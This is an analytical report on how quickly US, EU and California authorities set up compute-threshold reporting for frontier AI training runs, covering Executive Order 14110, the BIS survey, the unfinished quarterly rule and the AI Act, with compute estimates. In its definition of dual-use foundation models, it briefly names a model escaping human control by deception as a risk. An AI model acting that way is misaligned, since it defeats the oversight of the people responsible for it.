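# How quickly governments put compute-threshold reporting for frontier AI training runs in place, 2023 to 2026

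## What a compute-threshold report is and how its speed can be measured

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to the developer of an AI model. The United States adopted one by executive order in October 2023, at 10^26 arithmetic operations. European Union legislators agreed in December 2023 on the AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10^25. California enacted its own law for the largest models in September 2025. Each measure requires developers above a certain scale to report to government, publish information, or both. How quickly governments got these duties working depends a good deal on what one counts as a report and which start and end dates one uses.

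### Training runs, operations and the choice of trigger

The AI models these laws cover are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In a training run, computers pass text or other data through a model and adjust its parameters a little at a time, so that the model learns from the data. Each addition or multiplication in the run counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute.

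That total is easy to confuse with the speed of the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single A100, an NVIDIA chip for AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. One such chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, which is why developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

Training compute can serve as a reporting trigger before a model exists, because a company has to reserve chips and money before it starts training. Lawmakers could have used the number of users or the results of capability tests instead, but a model has no users before release and cannot be tested before it exists. Compute is also a single number that the company can work out from records it already keeps, and a cloud provider could in principle confirm it without seeing the model's design or data.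 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large runs are hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity.

The other attraction of a compute threshold is that few companies reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million, not counting staff or experiments. Those costs rule out academic groups and most small firms. (Heim and Koessler call their rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour optimistic. The figures also seem to assume chips running at around 70% of peak speed, and at the 35% in the example below the cost would roughly double.) Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is sceptical of thresholds in general, but it says the basic intention of the 2023 order was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the federal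 government, and accepts that a threshold was fine for that. Compute has had critics as a measure of risk throughout, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who expressed doubts in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* tries to answer his doubts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that later advised Newsom, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

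### Estimating training compute

The simplest method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of running

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends it as the main method for regulators because a developer can use it without revealing how the model works. The share of peak performance is the least certain input. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues say language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the theoretical maximum.

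A cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second when it runs at 35% of peak. At that rate it reaches 10^25 operations in about 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days, and 10^26 in about a month. xAI brought the first cluster of this size online in Memphis in July 2024, so the example is not extreme. The last row of the table uses the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

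| Chips (H100) | Share of peak | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60% | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 100,000 | 35% | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 100,000 | 20% | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 16,384 | 35% | 20 days | 202 days |

The figure of 10^15 operations per second for the chip is about half what NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual number format for training. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips parameters that developers have set to zero, and ordinary calculation runs at half the speed. Half of 1,979 trillion is about 989 trillion, which the Commission also uses in its own worked examples, so 10^15 is right to within about 1%. Using the advertised figure would give crossing times half as long as the real ones.

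The H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. A developer who trained in 8-bit at the same share of peak speed would therefore cross either threshold in about half the time.

A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the chips. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the forward pass, in which the model processes data, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. Erben and colleagues report that the chip-based and model-based estimates differ by at most a factor of two.

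These compute estimates are imprecise, but mostly good enough for measuring timing. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, and the 100,000-chip cluster performs 30% of 10^25 operations in one day.

### Before, during or after the run

These speeds determine what a reporting deadline can achieve. Erben and colleagues say that large training runs usually last two to four months. On the example cluster, the model would pass 10^25 on the fourth day. If the law gave the developer two weeks from then to report, the cluster would have done about five times the threshold amount of computation by the deadline. A report due at 10^26 would arrive a month or more into the run, and one due at the end of the run would reach the authority when little remained to decide except the release.

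Reporting before the run is feasible because the developer knows early, though with varying confidence. Erben and colleagues reconstruct the sequence:

- 3 to 12 months ahead, a company plans its infrastructure and has only a rough idea of the model's size.
- 1 to 3 months ahead, it settles the design and the approximate amount of data.
- 2 to 6 weeks ahead, it runs small experiments that predict how the full run will behave.
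- In the last days or two weeks, it commits the chips, and its estimate becomes reliable.

They favour a first notice at that last point, with fuller submissions once training ends and once the model is final. The study is slightly imprecise about the date, as its summary puts the first notice three to four weeks ahead, and much of it rests on limited public data and informal conversations with company employees. Even so, an early notice clearly gives the authority time to prepare but can't contain test results, since there is no model to test.

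Some models cross a reporting threshold only after the main training run, because developers increasingly use compute afterward, for instance to improve a model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues estimate that this later work made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1 model. With the same split, a developer who used 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations on the main run would finish at about 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission therefore tells developers who expect to stay under the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use. If companies move to continuous training with no clear start or end, it will be hard to define "before the run".

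### Three things that all get called reporting

Advance notice covers a run that a company is planning and may not have begun. The 2023 order required this kind of notice, which Heim and Koessler summarise as covering "any ongoing or planned activities" to develop models above 10^26 operations. Advance notice gives the government the longest warning, but the plans reported may change.

Notification is a report to a public authority that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will. Since the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, a notification can fall due before any training has happened, much like advance notice. But a plan is enough to trigger advance notice, whereas notification requires that the developer know, or be able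 reasonably to foresee, that the model will cross the threshold. A notification mainly contains the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an account of how the developer arrived at it.

Disclosure is information that a developer publishes, typically when it releases a model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure, although some reports under it go to the state's emergency office, Cal OES. Training is over by the time a model is released, so disclosure gives no warning of a run. It is also the easiest of the three to start, since a company can post a document on its website without any agency having built a system to receive it. A disclosure law may therefore look faster than a notification law simply because it needed less infrastructure.

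### Five dates instead of one

Five milestones make the cases comparable:

- The decision is the day on which a government commits itself, by signing an order or a law or by reaching political agreement on one.
- The first binding duty falls on the first day when a company would break the law by staying silent.
- A working channel exists once a company has somewhere to send its report, such as a questionnaire or an official mailbox.
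- The first report received is the day an authority actually holds one.
- The power to enforce begins when the authority can compel an answer or punish a failure.

The lead time is the interval from the decision to any later milestone.

These dates can be far apart, and in the EU they give at least three defensible measures of speed. Erben and colleagues date the final political agreement to December 2023, the Act's entry into force to 1 August 2024 and the start of the duties for general-purpose models to 2 August 2025. The lead time to a binding duty is therefore about 20 months from the agreement, or 12 from entry into force, which makes the process look faster. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties they explain took effect. For reporting, SCAI's *Guidelines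 for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Sorbonne University copy of the Commission's notice, gives a dedicated mailbox at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It also notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* dates the start of full enforcement powers to August 2026, a year after the duties began and some 32 months after the agreement.

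The order of the milestones isn't fixed either. A statute can set the date a reporting duty takes effect long in advance, and if the agency is still writing the form on that date, companies owe a report that nobody can receive. Reports can also arrive before anyone is able to check them. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that developers supply. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's chip-based and model-based estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, but they concede that this would not expose a developer who falsified its figures. The date an authority gains the power to enforce is therefore little evidence of whether it could detect a wrong figure.

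Some milestones never arrive. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for regular reports on large training runs, for instance, never became a binding duty.

### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: US Executive Order 14110
- December 2023: political agreement on the EU AI Act
- 26 January 2024: mandatory US survey of AI developers
- 1 August 2024: entry into force of the EU AI Act
- 11 September 2024: US proposal for quarterly reports
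- 20 January 2025: revocation of Executive Order 14110
- 2 August 2025: first EU duties for general-purpose models
- 29 September 2025: signature of California's SB 53
- August 2026: start of full EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models

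## October 2023 to January 2024: the executive order and the mandatory survey

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the federal government, and Commerce sent them a mandatory questionnaire on day 88. Commerce could act that quickly because it wrote no new rule and relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law it already used to send compulsory surveys to makers of circuit boards, rocket engines and other goods that matter to the military.

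### What section 4.2 required

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, so companies did not have to report anything until the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, required it. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed her to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, and from anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

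"Dual-use" normally describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that ran the survey, later restated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks, or escaping human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards that block users from these abilities.

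Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

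Holders of large clusters had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

Red-team tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of Commerce. The order gave NIST 270 days to write it, until 26 July 2024, six months after reporting was due to start. In the meantime, companies had to describe any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had not run any had no results to report.

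Raimondo could set the technical conditions for who had to report, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until she did, interim thresholds applied. The last column of the table converts these thresholds into numbers of NVIDIA H100 chips, assuming training at 35% of peak speed as in the earlier example.

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold | Rough equivalent |
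|---|---|---|
| A model | more than 10^26 operations | 33 days on 100,000 chips |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | 3.3 days on 1,000 chips |
| A computing cluster | peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | about 100,000 chips |

The biological threshold is a thousandth of the general one. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in hardware, as Heim and Koessler estimate, then 10^23 cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory or a small firm could afford. The argument that compute thresholds spare small developers therefore does not hold for the biological threshold. But BIS may never have applied it. In September 2024 the agency wrote that it would deal with biological models "in a separate survey", which suggests that the January survey left them out.

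The cluster threshold complemented the model threshold because the government could use it to learn who had the capacity for a 10^26 run, even if nobody had declared one. It was ambiguous, though, because the order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a number format. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been well under the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, but over it in 8-bit, at about 1.2 × 10^20.

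The interim threshold for models, 10^26 operations, probably did little to decide who had to report in January 2024. It covered any model that "was trained" with more than that amount, and BIS judged in September 2024 that this level still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, and it must have chosen them mostly based on what it knew or guessed about their plans.

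Section 4.2 also covered foreign customers of US cloud companies, but under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Within the same 90 days, Commerce had to propose regulations making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The choice of law affected the timing. A proposed regulation has no legal force, so on day 90, when AI developers would already have had a duty to answer, cloud companies would have had only a draft to comment on.

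### How BIS met the deadline

BIS's legal power came from section 705 of the DPA, which lets the President obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", expressly including information for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. Agencies usually create a new federal duty by publishing a draft rule, taking comments and then issuing a final version. The words "or otherwise" allowed BIS to send a questionnaire without those steps.

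BIS also already held the power. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had delegated it to Commerce, which had passed it on to BIS. So by October 2023 BIS had staff, forms and long experience of compulsory surveys. Most agencies given a 90-day deadline for a new programme have to build these first.

The Paperwork Reduction Act could still have delayed the AI survey. Under the act, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a covered federal questionnaire unless it displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to seek OMB's approval separately for each survey, but it now has a standing clearance for industry surveys in general, number 0694-0119. BIS explained in a 2025 renewal filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, that separate approvals can take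 "a considerable amount of time" and that the standing clearance gives each survey a fast track. To renew the clearance, BIS published a notice in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and took comments for 60 days. A comment period that long would have taken two-thirds of the time BIS had for the AI survey.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably used the standing clearance for the AI survey, but the published documents do not prove it. The strongest evidence is in the 2025 filing, where BIS lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had conducted since the previous renewal. The January survey is the only known BIS survey that this title could describe, but BIS gives no date for the assessment. In the 2024 proposed rule, BIS names the same clearance only for the future quarterly reports and does not say which approval covered the January questionnaire.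 BIS filed a separate justification for its microelectronics survey under 0694-0119. A matching document for the AI survey would settle the question, but none appears to be public.

Whether OMB's clearance covered the survey matters mainly for enforcement. BIS told OMB that most surveys under the clearance cover employment, finances, supply chains and research, and that some add "a few non-standard questions". Almost everything on the order's list is non-standard, such as who holds a model's weights or whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A company that wanted to resist could have argued that BIS could not penalize it for refusing to answer, because the survey went beyond what OMB had approved. It is hard to say how a court would have ruled on that argument, and a company in regular contact with the government had good reasons not to try it.

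The 2025 filing also describes how BIS normally runs a survey:

1. BIS circulates a draft to experts in government and universities and to representatives of the industry, and revises the form.
2. It sends each company a personal letter signed by BIS management, with a fact sheet on what it wants to know.
3. The letter directs the company to a web page with the questionnaire, which most companies fill in as a spreadsheet.
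4. BIS analyses the answers and usually delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after the original request.

The average BIS survey takes a company 11 hours to complete, and BIS expects about 28,000 companies a year to respond to its surveys. The AI survey must have gone to far fewer companies and taken each one longer, with much harder questions. If BIS followed its normal practice, the AI companies saw a draft before January, though 88 days left little time for one.

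The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the questionnaire on Friday, 26 January 2024, the last working day before the 90-day deadline that Sunday. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a BIS press release from September, called it a "pilot survey". That seems a fair description, because the order had asked for information on an ongoing basis and a single questionnaire gives the government one snapshot. Commerce met the deadline for starting to require reports, but it had not yet set up regular reporting. It proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September to do that, but never finalized it.

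### What is known about the answers

The White House announced on Monday 29 January that Commerce was using its powers to make companies report on the most powerful models, including safety test results, and on large computing clusters. The law firm Mayer Brown concluded that this referred to a mandatory survey only in September, after BIS had mentioned the survey in its proposed rule (*US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*, 2024, republished on Mondaq). So even specialist lawyers seem to have known for more than seven months that a requirement existed without knowing what form it took. The announcement is good evidence that Commerce demanded information, but it came one working day after the survey went out and doesn't show that anyone had replied.

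Evidence that companies replied to the survey comes from the proposed rule that BIS released on 9 September 2024. In it, BIS wrote that it had used the survey to collect the information the order called for. Companies "that have already submitted complete information" would not have to resubmit it, but they would have to send updates every quarter, a point that Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* highlighted for the law firm's clients.

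Commerce was more specific in October. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. It does not mention model weights or their protection, the other item on the order's list. The department may have left them out for brevity, or because companies are especially reluctant to discuss security.

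All of this is the government's account of its own programme, and the October statement is a press release celebrating an anniversary, but I would be surprised if it were false.

 The companies concerned would have known at once, and the claim names three distinct kinds of report.

The questionnaire does not appear to be public, and BIS has not said in these documents how many companies received it, which ones, when answers were due, when they arrived, or whether any company refused. The one figure in the proposed rule is BIS's estimate that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024. That range does not show how many companies were surveyed, because the survey went to companies that were developing or planning models and might not have exceeded any threshold. The lower bound of zero is also odd, since BIS had by then collected answers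 about clusters. BIS may have kept the range vague to protect its respondents.

The law requires some of this secrecy. Section 705 bars BIS from publishing what companies submit unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS also promises respondents that it will share their information outside government only in aggregate and will use the available exemptions to freedom-of-information requests. These rules explain why nobody outside government has seen the answers. They do not obviously cover a blank questionnaire or a count of recipients, although with so few companies, even a count might help outsiders guess the names.

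These gaps limit how precisely anyone can time the case:

| Milestone | Date | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 30 October 2023 | 0 |
| Working channel | 26 January 2024 | 88 |
| First binding duty | the survey's due date, not public | 88 or more |
| First report received | between 26 January and 9 September 2024 | 88 to 315 |
| Power to enforce | before the order | 0 |

The first report probably came near the early end of that range. In its later proposal, BIS gave companies 30 days to answer detailed questions. If it allowed the same time in January, answers were due on 25 February 2024, day 118. This is a guess, but a due date after the summer seems unlikely, because the proposed rule BIS had drafted by early September treated the survey as complete.

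BIS already had enforcement powers under section 705, which let it issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It has not said whether it used any of them on an AI company.

### Whether a defence-production law can reach safety tests

Using an existing law saved Commerce months, but it exposed the survey to the objection that Congress never meant the law for this purpose. Mehra (2025) sets out the critics' case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded and is the plausible source of the reporting duty. But the section covers only information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the DPA, so the government's power to ask questions depends on what the DPA is for.

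Mehra argues that the DPA exists to make sure the country has the goods and services it needs for defence. She points to its main tools, which let the President prioritise defence orders and pay for extra production capacity, and to its history. President Truman used it to expand industry during the Korean War, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump and Biden to get vaccine materials during the pandemic. Each of these uses dealt with a physical shortage or bottleneck. She argues that AI is not in short supply, and that the government used the order to gather knowledge about models to prepare for future regulation.

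The DPA's history supports Mehra's reading less than she suggests. Congress has widened the law's definition of "national defense" several times, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems. Mehra also thinks that Trump exceeded the law when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and that Biden did so when he used it to speed up baby-formula production. Both presidents may have been wrong, but her reading is narrower than the way they used the law.

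BIS had made the government's case four months earlier, in the preamble to its proposed rule. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and that dual-use foundation models could make those products much better. The government therefore needs to know several things:

- It needs to know how many companies are building such models or have the hardware to do so, in case it has to stimulate development.
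- It needs to know how developers test their models, because military equipment has little margin for unpredictable behaviour.
- It needs to know how well developers protect the models, because an enemy could disable or manipulate one that the armed forces rely on.
- It needs to know what dangerous abilities the models have, so that the defence industry can prepare for adversaries who use them.

This argument is strong for training plans and clusters. A count of who can build an important technology is close to an industry study under section 705, and BIS has long done the same for semiconductors. The argument is also reasonable for security, since a buyer wants to know whether an enemy could tamper with the product. It is weakest for tests of whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. BIS says the results would show whether the defence industry needs investment to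 counter the threat. They might, but the more natural reason to want them is to protect the public from the model, and a law about defence production is an awkward basis for that.

Mehra says the order used the DPA against "generic societal harms", and she quotes passages about discrimination, displaced workers and the labelling of AI-generated content. None of those passages is in section 4.2, which ties its reporting duty to the availability of safe and reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure. She also does not address BIS's preamble in her brief, though it contains the link to defence that she says is missing.

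She also argues that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read powers of great economic or political significance into a law that does not clearly grant them. She concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations and that she has no figures for what the reports would cost. BIS estimated that the later, quarterly version would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the burden is small for some of the best-funded companies in the world, so the doctrine is a poor fit. The small burden also weakens her claim that the reports would slow American developers in a race with China.

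The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Mehra thinks a court would probably defer to a president who ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also considers it lawful to order developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is more intrusive than anything in section 4.2(a). She wants a concrete link to defence, a specific threat and a tangible need. Commerce could have met much of that demand by drafting its justification differently while asking mostly the same questions. The tests for biological weapons would have been the hardest item to defend.

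No court seems to have decided the matter. Mehra was still writing about judicial review as a future possibility in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

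## February 2024 to January 2025: the quarterly reporting rule that was proposed and never finished

The one-off survey of January 2024 did not meet the 2023 order's requirement for ongoing reports, so on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter. The public had 30 days to comment. President Donald Trump revoked the order 101 days after the comment period closed, before BIS had issued a final rule, and no company had to file a quarterly report.

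### From a questionnaire to a standing duty

Under BIS's industrial survey regulations, a company does not have to report anything until BIS sends it a survey. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes this gap. To track AI development, BIS would have had to send a new survey each time it wanted updated information. It could also survey only companies it already suspected of building large models, so a company that had quietly rented 100,000 chips could have stayed silent without breaking any rule.

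The proposal, published in the Federal Register, would have made companies come forward themselves. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, US organisations including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The procedure had five steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS a notice of any large training run or computing cluster it plans in the next six months.
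2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it, and BIS can repeat this until it is satisfied.
4. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has 7 days, with the option of asking for more.
5. Once the company has nothing to report, it says so for seven quarters in a row and can then stop.

The last step would have kept a company in contact with BIS for almost two years after it trained a single large model.

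The questions would have covered the order's three subjects: training plans, control of model weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information" on safety, reliability or national security risks, and wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" these subjects. BIS could therefore have changed the questions every quarter without issuing another rule, which is why the trade associations wanted a say in drafting them.

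### What would have triggered a notice

A training run above 10^26 operations was one trigger, as in the order. BIS settled a detail of counting that the order had left open. The basic step in training a model is to multiply two numbers and add a third, and BIS specified that this counts as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would have put a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 8 × 10^25, under the threshold. (The formula of six operations per parameter per token already follows BIS's convention.)

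The draft was less clear about what counted as a single run. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run, but did not specify whether to add these stages together. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning would have exceeded the threshold only if the two counted as one run.

The other trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster, and here BIS changed the order's definition:

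| | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | one data centre | no such condition |
| Links between machines | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |

Dropping the first condition would have stopped a company from avoiding the rule by splitting 120,000 chips between two buildings joined by fast links. Raising the link speed would have narrowed the rule by excluding clusters with slower networks, which are less suitable for very large runs.

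The words "without sparsity" roughly doubled the number of H100s a company needed to reach 10^20 operations per second. NVIDIA's advertised 16-bit speed assumes sparsity, and at that speed about 51,000 chips would be enough. Without sparsity, a company needs about 101,000. xAI's Memphis cluster, taken as a round 100,000 H100s, would have fallen about 1% short, which may help explain why BIS's range of zero to 15 covered companies started at zero. But the definition named no number format, and in 8-bit arithmetic the same cluster would have qualified easily.

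### A run in June

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a company with 100,000 H100s decided in March to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 10 June. At 35% of peak speed, the run would take 66 days. The draft set no deadline for BIS to respond, so this example assumes it takes a week each time.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company emails its notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
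| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 22 May | The company's answers are due |
| 29 May | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
| 10 June | Training starts |
| 12 June | The corrected answer is due |
| 13 July | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 15 July | The company's second notice is due |
| 15 August | Training ends |
| 15 October | The company's third notice is due |

BIS would have learned of the run 56 days before it started and 89 days before it crossed the threshold, much earlier than if the report had been due at the threshold. BIS could not have used this warning to stop or delay the run, because the proposal only let it collect information.

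The May answers could have described security and plans for testing but not results, since the model did not exist yet. The answers to the July notice would have been due around 21 August, six days after training ended, so they might have included some early results. The full red-team results would most likely have come after the October notice, by which time the company might have released the model.

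The company might not have had to report the run in October at all. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as those planned for the next six months, but the draft regulation itself required them to identify only planned activities. If the company had no further run or cluster planned, it could have read the regulation literally, written that it had nothing to report, and received no questions about the finished model. BIS could still have sent a one-off survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but the rule was meant to make that unnecessary. BIS could have resolved the discrepancy by adding a sentence to the final version.

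A company that decided late to start a run could also have passed the threshold before its first notice was due. If it decided on 16 April to start a run on 20 April, the run would have passed 10^26 on 23 May with the same chips, and the notice would have been due on 15 July. This is unlikely, because companies usually reserve chips months ahead, but the draft did not say how firm an intention had to be before it counted as a plan. BIS defined "knowledge" but never used the word in the reporting duties.

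### What companies objected to

The best record of the industry's view is the comments that three trade associations filed on 11 October 2024, the last day for comments: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce*, 2024). Cloud companies had as much at stake as AI developers because of the cluster trigger. Mobile World Live's *US proposes tougher tech safety reporting rules* named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as likely to be covered.

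CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber mostly wanted fewer reports, and none of them asked BIS to drop the rule. CCIA and SIIA proposed reporting once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted one report a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions, and warned that BIS itself would struggle to review so much material every quarter.

The three associations' main evidence was the reporting burden. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and all three called the figure far too low or at least an understatement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce based this on a survey of its members and gave the most concrete reason, that a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, modelling, red-teaming, sales forecasting and legal teams. But it described 333 hours as the maximum BIS expected per company. On BIS's own numbers it is the minimum, because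 five companies sharing the same total would spend 1,000 hours each. BIS did not show how it had reached 5,000, so nobody outside the agency could check either reading.

The associations are probably right that BIS's estimate was too low, but even ten times that estimate would be small compared with the cost of a 10^26 run. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger regulation, made the same comparison and supported quarterly notices in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

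BIS had a better answer than cost available to it. Erben and colleagues put the point at which a company settles a model's design at one to three months before training. If companies report only settled plans, and training runs start at random times of the year, the chance that a notice date falls between the decision and the start is the lead time divided by the gap between notices:

| Plan settled before the run | Quarterly notices | Half-yearly notices | Yearly notices |
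|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 months | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 1 month | 33% | 17% | 8% |

With yearly notices, BIS would have learned of most runs only after they had started. Yearly notices would also have left half of each year uncovered, because each one looked only six months ahead. BIS would have heard about more runs in advance if companies reported tentative plans, but even then the case for quarterly notices is fairly strong. BIS could have compromised with the associations by keeping the short quarterly email and asking its detailed questions less often.

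A second complaint was easier to fix. All three associations were unsure whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The draft regulation seemed to require only one report, since it covered acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, and a company does each of these once. But BIS wrote in the introduction that companies would keep filing for as long as they met the requirements, with a simple notification if nothing had changed. CCIA asked for roughly this kind of notification, so BIS could easily have agreed.

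The associations also disliked sending secrets by email. SIIA objected to encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, because an intruder in the inbox would get both. The Center for AI Policy, which disagreed with SIIA about frequency, also asked for an encrypted file-sharing platform. The draft required email only for the notices and let BIS choose another channel for the answers. But a thief could have learned from a notice alone that a company planned a 10^26 run in June, so the objection was sound. BIS could have set up a secure upload page.

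SIIA's comment is also the best public clue to what BIS asked in January 2024. SIIA suggested letting companies give fuller answers on whether they would "pause" development, on the role of outside evaluators in decisions to release a model, and on benchmarks, the standard tests of general performance. It did not quote the questionnaire, but these suggestions make sense only if the survey or a draft of the next one covered those subjects. SIIA also noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had agreed on principles for counting compute since the survey went out. The January answers may therefore have used several counting methods, which would have made them hard to compare.

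### Compute or performance

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accepted that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), it objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting. It argued that a model trained with less compute could be more dangerous than a larger one, and that BIS should set thresholds for performance instead. It pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had just published draft guidance that assessed risk by what a model could do.

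This is a good criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but it doesn't suit a rule about plans, since nobody can test a planned model. The institute's guidance helps developers manage a model's risks, whereas BIS wanted to know that a model was coming. Performance tests also have problems, and SIIA called the popular benchmarks imperfect proxies that companies might game. BIS could have kept compute for advance notice and added a performance trigger for finished models. That would have caught a strong model trained below 10^26, but it would also have led to arguments over which tests to use.

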